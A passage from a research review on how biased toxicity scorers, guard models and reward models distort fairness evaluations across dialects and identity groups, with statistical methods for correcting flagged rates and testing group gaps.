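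The study also provides evidence on whether better texts make better training data. Two annotators with a background in linguistics judged whether 1,120 of the generated texts were realistic and had the right label. In one setup, T5 generated only nonsense, yet adding its output to the training data gave a hate-F1 of 0.700, the joint best result for a language model without EDA. In another setup, 86% of the texts by Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, were realistic and 87% had the right label, but adding them raised hate-F1 only from 0.652 to 0.662. The small gain may be partly because the filter had left only about 300 hateful texts by Flan-T5, though a setup with about 500 by OPT reached 0.683.

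If careful human judgements of the texts predict F1 this badly, an average toxicity score is unlikely to do much better. Casula and Tonelli did not test toxicity scores, but their result is the strongest empirical evidence against inferring that higher scores mean better augmentation.

The human check also found that the models wrote about the requested target in only 36% to 66% of the texts, excluding one setup that produced only nonsense. One text meant to be about age attacked white men instead. A dataset may therefore cover targets unevenly even if researchers requested a balanced set.

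F1 by target still does not show whether a classifier treats groups fairly, because it combines false positives and misses in one number. A classifier could get a better hate-F1 for posts about religion by detecting more hatred, even while flagging more harmless posts about Muslims. F1 also depends on the share of posts that are hateful. With a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, F1 is 0.71 if 10% of posts about a group are hateful and 0.85 if 40% are. Some of the differences between targets in the table could therefore arise even if the classifier's error rates were the same for every target.

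### PersonaHate

In a much larger dataset, bias can enter at several of the four points. For *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had eight language models write about 34 identity groups in the voices of 2,285 invented characters, producing 791,283 usable texts. About half of the characters were based on real posts from 4chan's politics board. The team selected posts with a Perspective identity attack score above 0.7 to find hateful authors, then had GPT-4o describe the kind of person who might have written each one.

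Some of the selected posts look like false positives. In one, scored 0.84, someone with a law degree wants to leave the United States if Hillary Clinton wins and asks which countries would accept an immigrant. Another, scored 0.73, accuses left-wing people of hypocrisy about rich celebrities. The team also required posts to be longer than 500 characters. If Perspective already had the 501-character limit that Hartmann and colleagues later found, any text beyond that limit did not affect the scores.

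These errors probably matter less here than in a filter on the training data, because the posts themselves do not enter the dataset. With GPT-4o-mini, characters based on 4chan posts produced hateful text 21.3% of the time, compared with 6.8% for general-purpose characters. The selection therefore worked on average, although it would have missed authors who express hatred politely.

Six systems other than Perspective voted on each generated text, and a text counted as hateful if at least four classified it as hateful. Three people then checked a sample of 400 texts, and the vote matched their majority in 87% of cases. On the 281 texts where all three people agreed, the vote matched 98% of the time. These figures imply that it matched the majority on only about 61% of the 119 texts where they disagreed. Zhang and colleagues name reclaimed slurs, quotations and statements that depend on context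 as difficult cases.

Zhang and colleagues chose the 67,452 training texts so that each group had as many hateful examples as harmless ones. A group's name therefore doesn't help a classifier predict the label, which removes the imbalance that Dixon and colleagues found for "gay". Further training on PersonaHate raised the original Detoxify model's average F1 on four outside test sets from 71.1% to 75.4%.

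Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a classifier needs examples about the particular group it handles badly. They took 12 groups on which Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a small language model, did poorly without training. Its average F1 rose from 28.1% to 55.6% after training on about 2,000 texts about the group in question, and to 79.9% after training on the full set. They conclude that examples about other groups also help, although the full set is also more than 30 times larger. In a separate experiment with another model, training on 2,000 texts covering all 34 groups, rather than 2,000 about one group, raised average F1 on the outside test sets only from 70.8% to 72.6%.

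None of these results shows how the classifiers treat AAE. For the outside tests, Zhang and colleagues removed every text labeled "offensive" to compare hateful with harmless texts. This removed 77% of the roughly 25,000 tweets in the collection that Sap and colleagues had studied, where "offensive" was the label most closely associated with AAE. The remaining tweets can be used to measure how well a classifier detects hate speech, but they exclude most of the tweets where a dialect bias would be likely to appear.

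## Repairing or replacing the scorer

If a scorer's errors can reverse a comparison, the obvious remedy is a better scorer. Some researchers have tried to repair toxicity classifiers by changing the training. Many others will have to switch to a different tool anyway because Perspective is closing.

### Three ways to retrain a classifier

In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared three kinds of repair on the larger of the two tweet collections that Sap and colleagues had studied for dialect bias. They used 86,000 tweets, 32,000 of them toxic, and trained the language model RoBERTa separately for each repair.

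Filtering removes tweets that let a classifier learn a shortcut. One method, AFLite, trains many simple classifiers on different parts of the data, discards tweets that most of them label correctly, and repeats this until a third of the tweets remain. Another, DataMaps, records how confident a classifier is in each tweet's label during training to identify the easiest and hardest tweets. Researchers can then train on only the hardest third.

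Training against a bias-only model uses a second, crude classifier that sees only the suspect feature, for example how often words from a list of swear words, slurs and identity terms appear in a tweet. During training, the two classifiers make a joint prediction. If the crude classifier gets a tweet's label right, the main classifier has little to correct, so it learns mostly from tweets whose labels the listed words don't predict. The researchers discard the crude classifier after training.

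Zhou and colleagues used the language model GPT-3 to translate toxic-labelled tweets from African American English into White-aligned English. If a classifier rated the translation harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels.

The table shows the resulting false positive rates on three kinds of tweets.

| Training method | Tweets with identity terms | Tweets with swear words | AAE tweets |
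|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets, no repair | 10.2% | 64.7% | 16.8% |
| Random third | 9.3% | 67.2% | 16.7% |
| AFLite | 11.3% | 68.0% | 16.8% |
| Hardest third | 6.3% | 62.0% | 13.7% |
| Easiest third | 5.9% | 60.3% | 19.5% |
| Bias-only model, listed words | 11.2% | 44.6% | Not reported |
| Bias-only model, dialect | Not reported | Not reported | 16.1% |
| Relabelled AAE tweets | Not reported | Not reported | 12.7% |

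Training on the hardest third reduced false positives on identity terms by about 40% and slightly raised overall accuracy, to 94.5%. Training on the easiest third did even better on identity terms but had the worst results on AAE, so reducing one bias can worsen another. The bias-only model for listed words reduced false positives on swearing by 20 percentage points but lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 90.4%.

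Slurs and reclaimed words were barely tested. Judging by the published rates, only 14 of the 553 tweets containing them were labeled harmless, and the unrepaired classifier flagged 12 of those 14.

### Why dialect was harder to fix

The best filter reduced false positives on African American English by less than a fifth, and training against a dialect-only model had almost no effect. Zhou and colleagues also ran their classifiers on 12,000 tweets by people who had stated their race. Without repair, the classifier flagged 12.6% of tweets by African American authors and 7.2% of those by white authors, a ratio of 1.74. When it was trained on only the hardest third of the data, both rates fell by about one percentage point, so the ratio rose to 1.84. Relabelling the training data lowered the ratio to 1.53. Like the earlier studies of dialect, this test assumes that both groups write toxic tweets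 equally often.

Filtering and bias-only training probably work less well for dialect than for identity terms because they don't change the labels. Jigsaw had found the labels for identity terms mostly correct, but many of the labels on AAE tweets may be wrong. A filter can remove some of these tweets, but the classifier still learns from any wrong labels on the rest. Dialect also shows up in spelling, grammar and vocabulary, so a classifier has many ways to recognise it.

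Relabelling addresses the cause more directly, but this version was only a demonstration. In all three relabelled tweets that Zhou and colleagues print, GPT-3's translation also dropped a swear word or slur. "Retweet if you fuck with this", for instance, became "Retweet if you like this". That translation is right, but GPT-3 could also soften a real insult, which would then be labelled harmless. Three of the researchers checked 50 relabelled tweets and on average agreed with 84% of the changes, which suggests that around 150 of the 954 were doubtful. Zhou and colleagues warn against using the method in real applications and recommend human translations and AAE-speaking annotators.

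A more recent result, from Kim and colleagues' 2026 audit of five dialects, looks much better. They retrained a small filter of the same design as NSFW-T. When they trained it only on standard American English, its false positive rate on the dialects differed from its rate on standard English by an average of 11.5 percentage points. The gap disappeared when they trained it on equal shares of all six varieties, keeping the training set the same size. Even a training set with 1% dialect prompts, which would be about 40, reduced the gap to 0.1 points.

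This experiment avoided the annotators' misjudgments of dialect that had made the earlier repairs fail, because each dialect prompt was a translation of a standard prompt and kept its label. The task was also easy, since the harmless prompts came from ordinary photo captions and the toxic ones from a collection of risky prompts. The filter trained on balanced data was nearly 100% accurate. GPT-5.4 wrote the dialect prompts for both training and testing, so the filter may have learned GPT-5.4's version of each dialect. The result is good evidence that a few correctly labelled examples can remove a large gap, but it does not show how to get correct labels for real tweets.

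### What the replacements measure

Detoxify is the closest substitute for Perspective, but Hartmann and colleagues object that it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Detoxify's documentation also warns of bias against "already vulnerable minority groups". OpenAI's moderation service is free, like Perspective, but OpenAI can replace the underlying model without changing the model's name, so old and new scores might not be comparable.

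Guard models work from a written policy. Meta's Llama Guard 3 labels a text "safe" or "unsafe" and names the category of harm. Google's ShieldGemma gives the probability that a text violates the policy in its prompt, calculated from the probabilities it assigns to "Yes" and "No". A general language model can do the same job if a researcher describes what to look for.

| System | Who defines the harm | Output |
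|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Jigsaw | Scores for toxicity and narrower attributes |
| OpenAI's moderation service | OpenAI | Scores in 13 categories |
| Llama Guard 3 | MLCommons, an industry and research consortium, unless the user changes the prompt | Safe or unsafe, with a category |
| ShieldGemma | Google, unless the user changes the prompt | Probability that the text violates the policy |
| General language model as judge | Whoever writes the prompt | Whatever the prompt asks for |

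Changing the definition of toxicity can change which model scores worse, even if every scorer applies its definition correctly. Jigsaw's definition includes ordinary rudeness, whereas Llama Guard's hate category covers only text that "demeans or dehumanizes people" because of characteristics such as race. Suppose that, out of 1,000 replies each, model A writes 30 ordinary insults and 2 hateful statements, while model B writes 10 of each. Model A is worse by Jigsaw's definition, with 3.2% toxic replies compared with 2.0%, but model B is worse by the hate category alone, with 1.0% compared with 0.2%.

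A policy can also leave out a kind of harm. *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025) reports that guard models are accurate on hateful and toxic text but poor at detecting stereotypes. Llama Guard 3's F1 ranged from zero to 90% across the tests. This is probably partly because a stereotype need not demean anyone in the way the hate category requires. But a researcher who assumed that a guard model covers all harm to social groups would miss many stereotypes.

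Hartmann and colleagues see some progress in guard models because a written policy makes the definition visible. They add that it also lets whoever writes the prompt control the definition, and that researchers record prompt versions no more carefully than Jigsaw recorded Perspective versions. In their view, no available classifier offers both repeatable measurements and a clear definition of what it measures. Until one does, they recommend using open models with fixed versions, and publishing the prompt and settings whenever a language model acts as judge. They have also published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so that researchers can still compare new scorers with Perspective after it closes.

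Choosing a cutoff is also a policy decision. Ghimire built a teaching tool in which users choose the cutoff themselves, and argues that a seemingly neutral cutoff turns a biased score into discrimination. Users of a guard model may have to choose both the cutoff and the wording of the policy.

### Whether a system follows its policy

Reclaimed slurs are a good test of written policies because the policies differ in how they treat them, if they address them at all. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, argue that a friendly use by a member of the targeted group should not count as hate under Llama Guard's definition, since it demeans nobody. ShieldGemma's policy prohibits racial slurs but allows positive references to a protected group, so a friendly use of the n-word seems to fall under both clauses. A third guard model, WildGuard, has a category for toxic language and hate speech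 but doesn't define it.

Chance and Chang compared these three systems with OpenAI's moderation service, four general language models and Perspective on 300 posts containing the n-word, an anti-gay slur or "bitch". No system reliably agreed with annotators from the communities concerned, and all did worst on language reclaimed by black communities. Systems built for moderation were not consistently better than general models. Only systems that take their policy from a prompt could be steered. Giving them explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use changed their stated reasons more than their decisions. A better definition may therefore make a judge's explanation more convincing without making its decisions more accurate.

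This comparison has several problems. Llama Guard outputs a category of harm with each unsafe verdict, but the researchers counted every unsafe verdict as "derogatory", which would include posts flagged for sexual content. They describe OpenAI's service in one place as returning scores and in another as writing explanations, so its results are hard to interpret. The general models included GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are well behind the best models of late 2026.

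The annotations used as the standard are also uncertain. They come from Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, who recruited 21 people from the groups that the slurs target. Agreement among them was only 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the anti-gay slur and 0.21 for "bitch", on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators were untrained and saw posts without context, which may have lowered agreement, and the researchers do not claim that the annotators represent their communities. But if members of a group disagree this much, no single written policy can match all their judgements, and a system's failure to agree with them is partly due to the limits of the test.

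Chance and colleagues also asked whether each post should be reported if its author belonged to the group, and whether it should be if the author did not. For the n-word and the anti-gay slur, Perspective's scores were closer to the answers for authors outside the group. A system that takes a policy from a prompt could in principle also be given whether the author belongs to the group, but it would still have to use that information correctly.

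### Veiled hatred and harmless look-alikes

In October 2026, Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems on HateCheck and its versions in ten other languages. They used hateful text without slurs, swearing or explicit insults, and harmless text that resembles hatred, such as replies that quote a hateful statement to oppose it, denials of hateful views and friendly uses of swear words. The table gives the results for English.

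| System | Look-alikes flagged | Veiled hatred missed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 52.7% | 60.7% | None (no score) |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41.3% | 15.0% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0.87 |

The guard models clearly did better than the toxicity classifier, which could barely tell veiled hatred from harmless look-alikes. PolyGuard had the best AUC, 0.87, while human annotators had a balanced accuracy (the average of their detection rate and the share of harmless texts they left unflagged) of 0.99. The two measures are equal for a yes-or-no decision, but AUC reflects a system's whole ranking, so the comparison favors the systems. At its default threshold, PolyGuard's balanced accuracy was only about 0.69 because it flagged so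 many look-alikes. The larger Qwen3Guard reached about 0.83 despite its lower AUC.

The annotators' figure is high partly because HateCheck's developers had removed English texts on which annotators disagreed. In French, the annotators called 55% of the look-alikes hateful, and their balanced accuracy was 0.70. All three guard models did about as well or better in that language. Still, the systems did reliably worse than the annotators in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language.

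More capable guard models did better in most languages but not in all. In nine of the eleven, average AUC rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for each of the two larger models. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi written in Latin letters it did not rise. PolyGuard flagged 69% of the Arabic look-alikes, more than in any other language, and missed 16% of the veiled hatred. Its developers had trained it on both Arabic and Hindi.

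Two of the three researchers founded Tuteliq, a company that sells systems for detecting harmful behaviour online, and the third advises it. They therefore have an interest in showing that existing systems react to words rather than behaviour. They disclose these ties, and they tested none of the company's products. They also published their code and their results for every text, so the figures are easy to check.

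The more serious limitation is that all three guard models were built to judge requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy. Sabadin and colleagues gave PolyGuard each sentence as a user message with an empty reply. A guard model might flag a quotation of a hateful statement because its policy is cautious, even if it can detect that the writer opposes the statement. The test therefore shows how these models would perform as ready-made hate speech scorers, but it is weaker evidence of what they can detect.

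### Language models as judges of dialect

*Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos, 2024) tested three small language models as toxicity judges. The researchers used translation software and rewriting rules to convert ToxiGen statements into 60 varieties of ten language groups, and the models rated each statement from 1 to 5. On average, with ratings grouped into a few bands, the models matched the human ratings about 49% of the time, while their "dialectal consistency" was 96%.

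The second figure is less reassuring than it sounds. For a language with *m* dialects, dialectal consistency is

1 − (1/*m*) Σ |*A* − *A*d|,

where *A* is the judge's accuracy on the standard variety and *A*d is its accuracy on dialect *d*. Suppose a judge is right about 50 of 100 statements in standard English and right about the other 50 in AAE. Its accuracy is 50% both times, so its consistency is perfect, although it was right about every statement in only one of the two versions. The measure also cannot show whether the judge rated the dialect too harshly or too leniently. Faisal and colleagues show that overall accuracy was similar across dialects, which is compatible with a large bias.

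Emotion detection provides more direct evidence of such a bias. According to *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), the most accurate models wrongly detected anger and disgust more often, and joy less often, in texts with many features of African American English. GPT wrongly detected joy 1.6 times as often in texts with few of these features as in texts with many. A judge model that wrongly detects anger could also overrate toxicity, though the study did not test this.

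Reward models are another kind of automatic judge. Developers train them to predict which of two replies people would prefer, then use their scores to train chatbots. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 of them on pairs of replies with known preferences, in standard English and in African American English (AAE) produced by translation rules. All 17 were less accurate in AAE, by four percentage points on average, and the difference was statistically significant for 12. For the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one model scored a refusal above a reply that gave the number, but it reversed that ranking for the AAE version, "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

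All 17 models also gave the standard replies higher scores than the AAE translations, by 0.4 to 1.0 standard deviations. But on tweets that people had written in AAE and others had rewritten in standard English, six models scored the standard version higher, nine scored the AAE version higher and two showed no clear difference. The translation rules may partly explain this difference, because AAE speakers rated some of their output only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. The tweets were also unlike the conversations that reward models normally score. The evidence that reward models generally give AAE lower scores is therefore mixed. The loss of accuracy is more consistent, but the evidence for it comes entirely from the translated texts.

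*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) found a less uniform pattern in ten reward models. Each model scored the same correct answer to a reasoning problem twice, once with the problem in standard English and once with it in AAE. Eight models' scores changed with the dialect, but the direction depended on the task. On average, scores were higher with standard English for algorithm problems and with AAE for logic and planning problems. The effects were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation. These results do not contradict those of Mire and colleagues, who changed the dialect of both the question and the reply, while Yang changed only that of the question. The dialect of the reply matters more for grading generated text.

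### How far newer models close the gap

There is good evidence that newer models make better use of context. The small Qwen3Guard model flagged 52% of HateCheck's reclaimed slurs, whereas Perspective flagged 72% of them in 2020. The larger guard models were far better than a conventional classifier at separating veiled hatred from non-hateful text that resembles it. Language models also came much closer than Perspective to human ratings in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's test. A researcher who replaced Perspective with a good language model would probably get fewer errors overall.

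A scorer that makes fewer errors overall can still make more of them in some dialects. Yang found that recent models in every family tested, including GPT-5.5, still solved reasoning problems less reliably in AAE than in standard English. Judging toxicity is a different task, but it also requires understanding the text. In the five-dialect audit, OpenAI's moderation service also missed more toxic prompts in AAE. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026 on harmless and toxic replies matched across dialects and labeled by speakers of those dialects, so the size of the remaining gap is unknown.

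Even a small gap in false positive rates can matter when models rarely write anything toxic. Suppose a new judge detects 80% of toxic text and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless text in standard English and 1% in AAE. If 0.1% of a model's replies are toxic in each dialect, the judge flags 0.58% of the standard English replies and 1.08% of the AAE replies. Its false positive rates are far lower than the 2% and 6% in the earlier example, but the model still appears almost twice as toxic in AAE.

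## What a fair evaluation across dialects and protected attributes requires

A better scorer reduces these distortions without removing them, so researchers who compare language models have to measure the scorer's errors as well as the models' output, even when the scorer's overall accuracy is high. In *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) compared Perspective with human labels on 448,000 reader comments from news sites. Perspective labeled 92% of the comments correctly, but it was somewhat more likely to wrongly label a comment toxic if the comment disclosed a racial or ethnic identity (correlation 0.12). These errors were enough to produce a false finding that comments with more likes were slightly less toxic. With human labels, there was no detectable relationship. TeBlunthuis and colleagues also reviewed 48 studies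 that used text classifiers. Researchers reported measures such as precision in 85% of the studies but corrected the results for the classifier's errors in only one.

A fair comparison of language models takes five steps, several of which come from a protocol that Sabadin and colleagues propose for moderation systems:

1. Write down what counts as toxic and whose judgement decides it.
2. Build matched pairs of texts, and have speakers of each dialect write or check them.
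3. Measure the scorer's false positive rate and miss rate separately for each group.
4. Have people label a random sample of each model's output for each group.
5. Publish the scorer's version, the threshold and the date of scoring.

### Definitions and matched pairs

Evaluators need to define toxicity first because a different definition can reverse the ranking of two models, even if the scorer applies both definitions perfectly. They also need to decide in advance what to do with texts on which annotators disagree, or they could choose whichever rule favours their own model. Sabadin and colleagues ask evaluators to publish who labelled the texts, how those people relate to the community concerned, and how the team resolved disagreements.

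To test for dialect bias, each message should ideally have four versions: a harmless one and a toxic one in the standard variety, and the same pair in the dialect. Comparing the two harmless versions shows whether the dialect causes false positives, and comparing the two toxic ones shows whether it causes misses. Comparing harmless and toxic text within the same dialect, with as much shared wording as possible, shows whether the scorer can tell them apart. For protected attributes, the versions differ in the group they name, and evaluators leave out sentences such as "That's so gay", whose meaning changes when another group is substituted.

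Sabadin and colleagues reject test sets made only by machine translation, because people do not speak the way translated text reads. Machine translation can also leave out toxic prompts that human writers could include. In Kim and colleagues' audit of image filters across five dialects, GPT-5.4 refused to translate some of the toxic prompts, and the researchers kept only those it had translated into all five. If GPT-5.4 mostly refused the worst prompts, we can learn little from the audit about how the filters handle them.

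Matched pairs also make small differences easier to detect. Kim and colleagues used McNemar's test, which ignores pairs whose two versions got the same verdict and checks whether the remaining pairs split evenly. Suppose that, out of 1,000 harmless pairs, a scorer flags only the AAE version in 40 and only the standard version in 12. If dialect made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 1,000 tests.

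The toxic texts should include hatred without slurs or swearing, because otherwise a scorer could do well just by recognising those words. Sabadin and colleagues also want texts that mix languages or use another script, where communities write that way. They recommend keeping test sets out of training data and renewing them regularly, because abusive vocabulary changes quickly.

### Labels for the models' own output

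Matched pairs show whether dialect changes a classifier's decision, but not how often the classifier is wrong about a particular model's output. Measuring that requires people to label a random sample of the output in each dialect and about each group. If they labelled only the flagged texts, they would find false positives but not the toxic texts the classifier missed.

If 1% of the output is toxic, a random sample of 1,000 texts contains about ten toxic ones. If the scorer detects eight of the ten, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 49% to 94%. To address this, DeepMind in 2021 oversampled high-scoring texts and weighted the results to compensate. This helps as long as the sample also includes plenty of low-scoring texts, which include the toxic texts the scorer missed.

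Evaluators should fix one threshold for all groups before they see the results. The classifier's version and the date of scoring also matter, because Jigsaw's retraining of Perspective was enough to change the ranking of models in HELM.

### Correcting a flagged rate

Flagged texts include false positives and leave out misses. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out which effect is larger. Applied to toxicity, their result means that the flagged rate overstates the true rate whenever the true rate is below

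false positive rate / (false positive rate + miss rate).

If a classifier misses 20% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 2% of non-toxic ones, the share of texts it flags will be higher than the share that are toxic whenever fewer than 9% are toxic. If it wrongly flags 6%, that limit rises to 23%. Most current models write toxic text far less often than these limits, so their flagged rates are probably higher than their true rates of toxic text.

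Evaluators who have measured both error rates can undo the distortion. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction by solving the flagged-rate formula for the true rate:

true rate = (flagged rate − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate).

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. In the earlier example, a scorer with a detection rate of 80% flagged 2.78% of a model's texts in one dialect and 6.74% in another, where its false positive rates were 2% and 6%. The correction gives

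(2.78 − 2) / (80 − 2) = 1.0% and (6.74 − 6) / (80 − 6) = 1.0%,

so the model is equally toxic in both dialects.

This correction works only if it uses each dialect's own error rates. Using the average false positive rate of 4% for both dialects would give corrected rates of −1.6%, which is impossible, and 3.6%.

The models may need separate error rates too. In another earlier example, 1% of model A's texts and 0.5% of model B's were toxic, but model B got the worse score because it wrote more in the dialect that the scorer penalises. The scorer's false positive rate was 2.2% on model A's texts and 3.2% on model B's. Correcting the scores with these figures recovers the true rates. If evaluators used model A's error rates for both models, model B's corrected rate would be 1.8%, and it would still wrongly rank as more toxic than model A.

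Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. Language models judged answers to exam questions from two other models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. In biology, the difference between the judges' detection rate and false positive rate was 0.09 or 0.18 for Gemma's answers, depending on the judge, and 0.38 or 0.53 for Qwen's. A correction that applied the same judge error rates to both models confidently favoured the less accurate one. The correction divides by the difference between the two rates, so a small difference magnifies any mistake in them.

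### How uncertain error rates widen the interval

The error rates are themselves estimates from a limited number of labelled texts. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate, which in the terms used here is

[*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *t*²*d*(1 − *d*)/*m*₁] / (*d* − *f*)².

Here *q* is the share of the *n* scored texts that the classifier flags, and *t* is the corrected rate. The false positive rate *f* is measured on *m*₀ harmless texts, and the detection rate *d* is measured on *m*₁ toxic ones.

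Suppose evaluators estimated the 6% false positive rate from 500 harmless texts and the 80% detection rate from 100 toxic ones. Even if they score millions of texts, the corrected rate is 1% plus or minus 2.8 percentage points, so the true rate could be from zero to 3.8%. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the false positive rate. With a fixed labelling budget, evaluators would therefore do best to label about 59 harmless texts for every toxic one. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot, for example ten texts of each kind, and using its error rates to decide how to divide the remaining budget.

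To reduce the margin to half a point, the evaluators would need about 16,000 harmless texts. They could reach the same precision without a scorer by having people label about 1,500 random texts and counting the toxic ones. When toxic text is this rare, the correction saves labour only if evaluators can reuse the error rates many times. Fiedler shows that reusing them is risky and recommends first checking that they are similar for each model.

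### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method that does not need separate error rates. People label a random sample of the texts, and the scorer scores both the sample and everything else. The estimate is

flagged rate on all texts − (flagged rate in the sample − toxic share of the sample).

The part in brackets measures how much the scorer overstates toxicity. Suppose that a scorer flags 6.74% of 100,000 texts. In a random sample of 1,000, it flags 67 texts and people find 10 toxic, so it overstates toxicity by 5.7 percentage points. The estimate is 6.74 − 5.7, or about 1%. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus

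1.96 × √(variance of the scorer's errors / sample size + variance of its flags / number of other texts).

The method requires no assumption about the scorer's accuracy, but an inaccurate scorer widens the interval. Here the margin is about 1.5 points, compared with 0.6 from the 1,000 human labels alone, because the scorer's false positives add more noise than its correct flags remove.

*PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by weighting the scorer according to how well its flags predict the human labels, so a poor scorer does little damage. In this example the best weight is about 0.12, and using the scorer helps only as much as collecting about 9% more labels. If its false positive rate were 0.5% instead of 6%, it would help about as much as doubling the number of labels.

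Fiedler's simulations also support using this approach to compare models. The intervals from *PPI++* contained the true difference about as often as they should, even when the judge's accuracy differed between the models, because the method uses labels for each model separately. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) extends the idea to cases where a scorer is more accurate on some kinds of text than on others. Evaluators can apply it within each dialect, then combine the results, weighting each dialect by its share of the output.

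### When a gap is only chance

A common measure of unfairness is the gap between the highest and lowest group error rates. Sabadin and colleagues simulated a system with a true error rate of 10% for each of ten groups, using 100 test cases per group. The measured gap averaged 9.2 percentage points, even though the true gap was zero.

If ten groups have the same true rate of 10% and each is measured on 100 cases, the highest and lowest measured rates will differ by about 9 points on average. Each measured rate has a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100), or 3 points, and the highest and lowest of ten such estimates are on average about three standard errors apart. The gap grows with more groups and shrinks slowly with more cases, since halving it takes about four times as many cases per group.

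| Number of groups | 100 cases each | 200 cases each | 400 cases each | 800 cases each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 11.1 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

The bootstrap, a standard way to get a confidence interval by repeatedly resampling the data, does not solve the problem. The gap between the highest and lowest rates cannot be negative, so in the simulations the interval never included a true gap of zero. When the true gap was 10 points, a nominal 95% interval contained it only 64% to 76% of the time.

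Sabadin and colleagues recommend a permutation test instead. Evaluators pool the results from all groups, randomly reassign them to groups of the original sizes, and calculate the gap. They repeat this thousands of times. The average gap estimates what to expect under equal treatment, and the p-value is the share of repetitions with a gap at least as large as the observed one.

The test separates real disparities from noise in results on HateCheck and its versions in ten other languages. The larger Qwen3Guard model flagged harmless texts that resemble hate speech at rates that differed by 11.2 points between the best and worst languages, but the gap expected by chance was 11.6. The gap in the rate of missed texts for veiled hatred was 68.6 points, compared with 23.5 expected by chance. The expected gaps are large partly because many test cases come from the same sentence template and tend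 to get the same verdict. Evaluators therefore have to shuffle whole templates, and precision depends more on the number of templates than on the number of sentences.

With a baseline error rate of 10%, evaluators need about 200 cases per group for an 80% chance of detecting that one group's rate is 10 points higher, and about 800 to detect a 5-point difference. They need this many harmless texts per group to compare false positives, and as many toxic texts to compare misses. To detect a smaller difference in false positives, such as a judge flagging 1% of harmless replies in AAE and 0.5% in standard English, a conventional calculation gives about 4,700 harmless replies in each, though matched pairs would reduce the number.

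The gap also ignores every group between the two extremes. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, prefer the variance of the error rates across all groups. It is too high on average as well, but by a known amount:

expected variance = true variance + average sampling variance.

Subtracting the sampling variance removes the excess. The bootstrap adds a second layer of sampling noise, so their "double-corrected" estimate subtracts that too. On a dataset of adults' incomes, the usual measures indicated significant disparities between groups, but these were no longer significant after the correction. This doesn't prove equal treatment, because a small test can easily miss a real difference. Sabadin and colleagues therefore want evaluators to report the error rate of the worst-served group, with its interval, whatever the test finds.

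### What to measure before calling ToxiGAN better

The same steps apply to methods that generate toxic training data. Li and colleagues reported that ToxiGAN had the best average hate-F1 and that its texts had high Detoxify scores. With RoBERTa, it averaged 48.4 over five runs, narrowly ahead of the language model Mistral, which averaged 47.9 when given five example posts per category. On HateXplain, Mistral led by 44.2 to 41.6.

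To find out which method produces more toxic text, people should label a random sample of each method's output and record each text's dialect and the groups it names. With 400 texts per method, a difference between 70% and 60% toxic would be about three standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. The labels can also be used to correct the Detoxify figures. In the invented comparison of two augmentation methods, the scorer flagged 57.5% of method A's texts and 64% of method B's, with false positive rates of 5% and 40%. After correction, the toxic rates are 70% for method A and 60% for method B, so method A produced more toxic text even though a smaller share of its texts was flagged.

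The classifiers trained on each method's output need their own tests, all at the same threshold. These tests must measure the false positive rates on harmless AAE text, harmless White-aligned text, and harmless text that names each group, as well as the detection rates for toxic text of the same kinds. HateXplain records which groups its posts target, so a breakdown by group could start there. The four datasets are unlikely to contain 800 harmless AAE texts with reliable labels, so someone would have to collect these and have people who know the dialect label them.

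Evaluators should train every classifier several times and publish how much the results vary, both overall and for each group. A half-point lead means little if the scores vary by a point between runs.

One of these figures may improve while another worsens. For example, a method might raise average hate-F1 by one point but also raise the false positive rate on harmless AAE text from 5% to 12%. A team that uses the classifier to find posts for human review might accept this, but a platform that deletes posts automatically should not. Calling the method better because it improves average F1 would be misleading without also mentioning the increase in false positives.

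### Objections

The most practical objection is cost. Testing five dialects with 800 harmless and 800 toxic texts each, and five annotators per text, takes 40,000 judgements. With 200 texts of each kind, it takes 10,000. Perspective was free, but few academic teams could afford this much annotation for every paper. However, the matched pairs need labels only once, and many teams could then use them. A team with less money can also test its scorer only on standard English and limit its model rankings to standard English.

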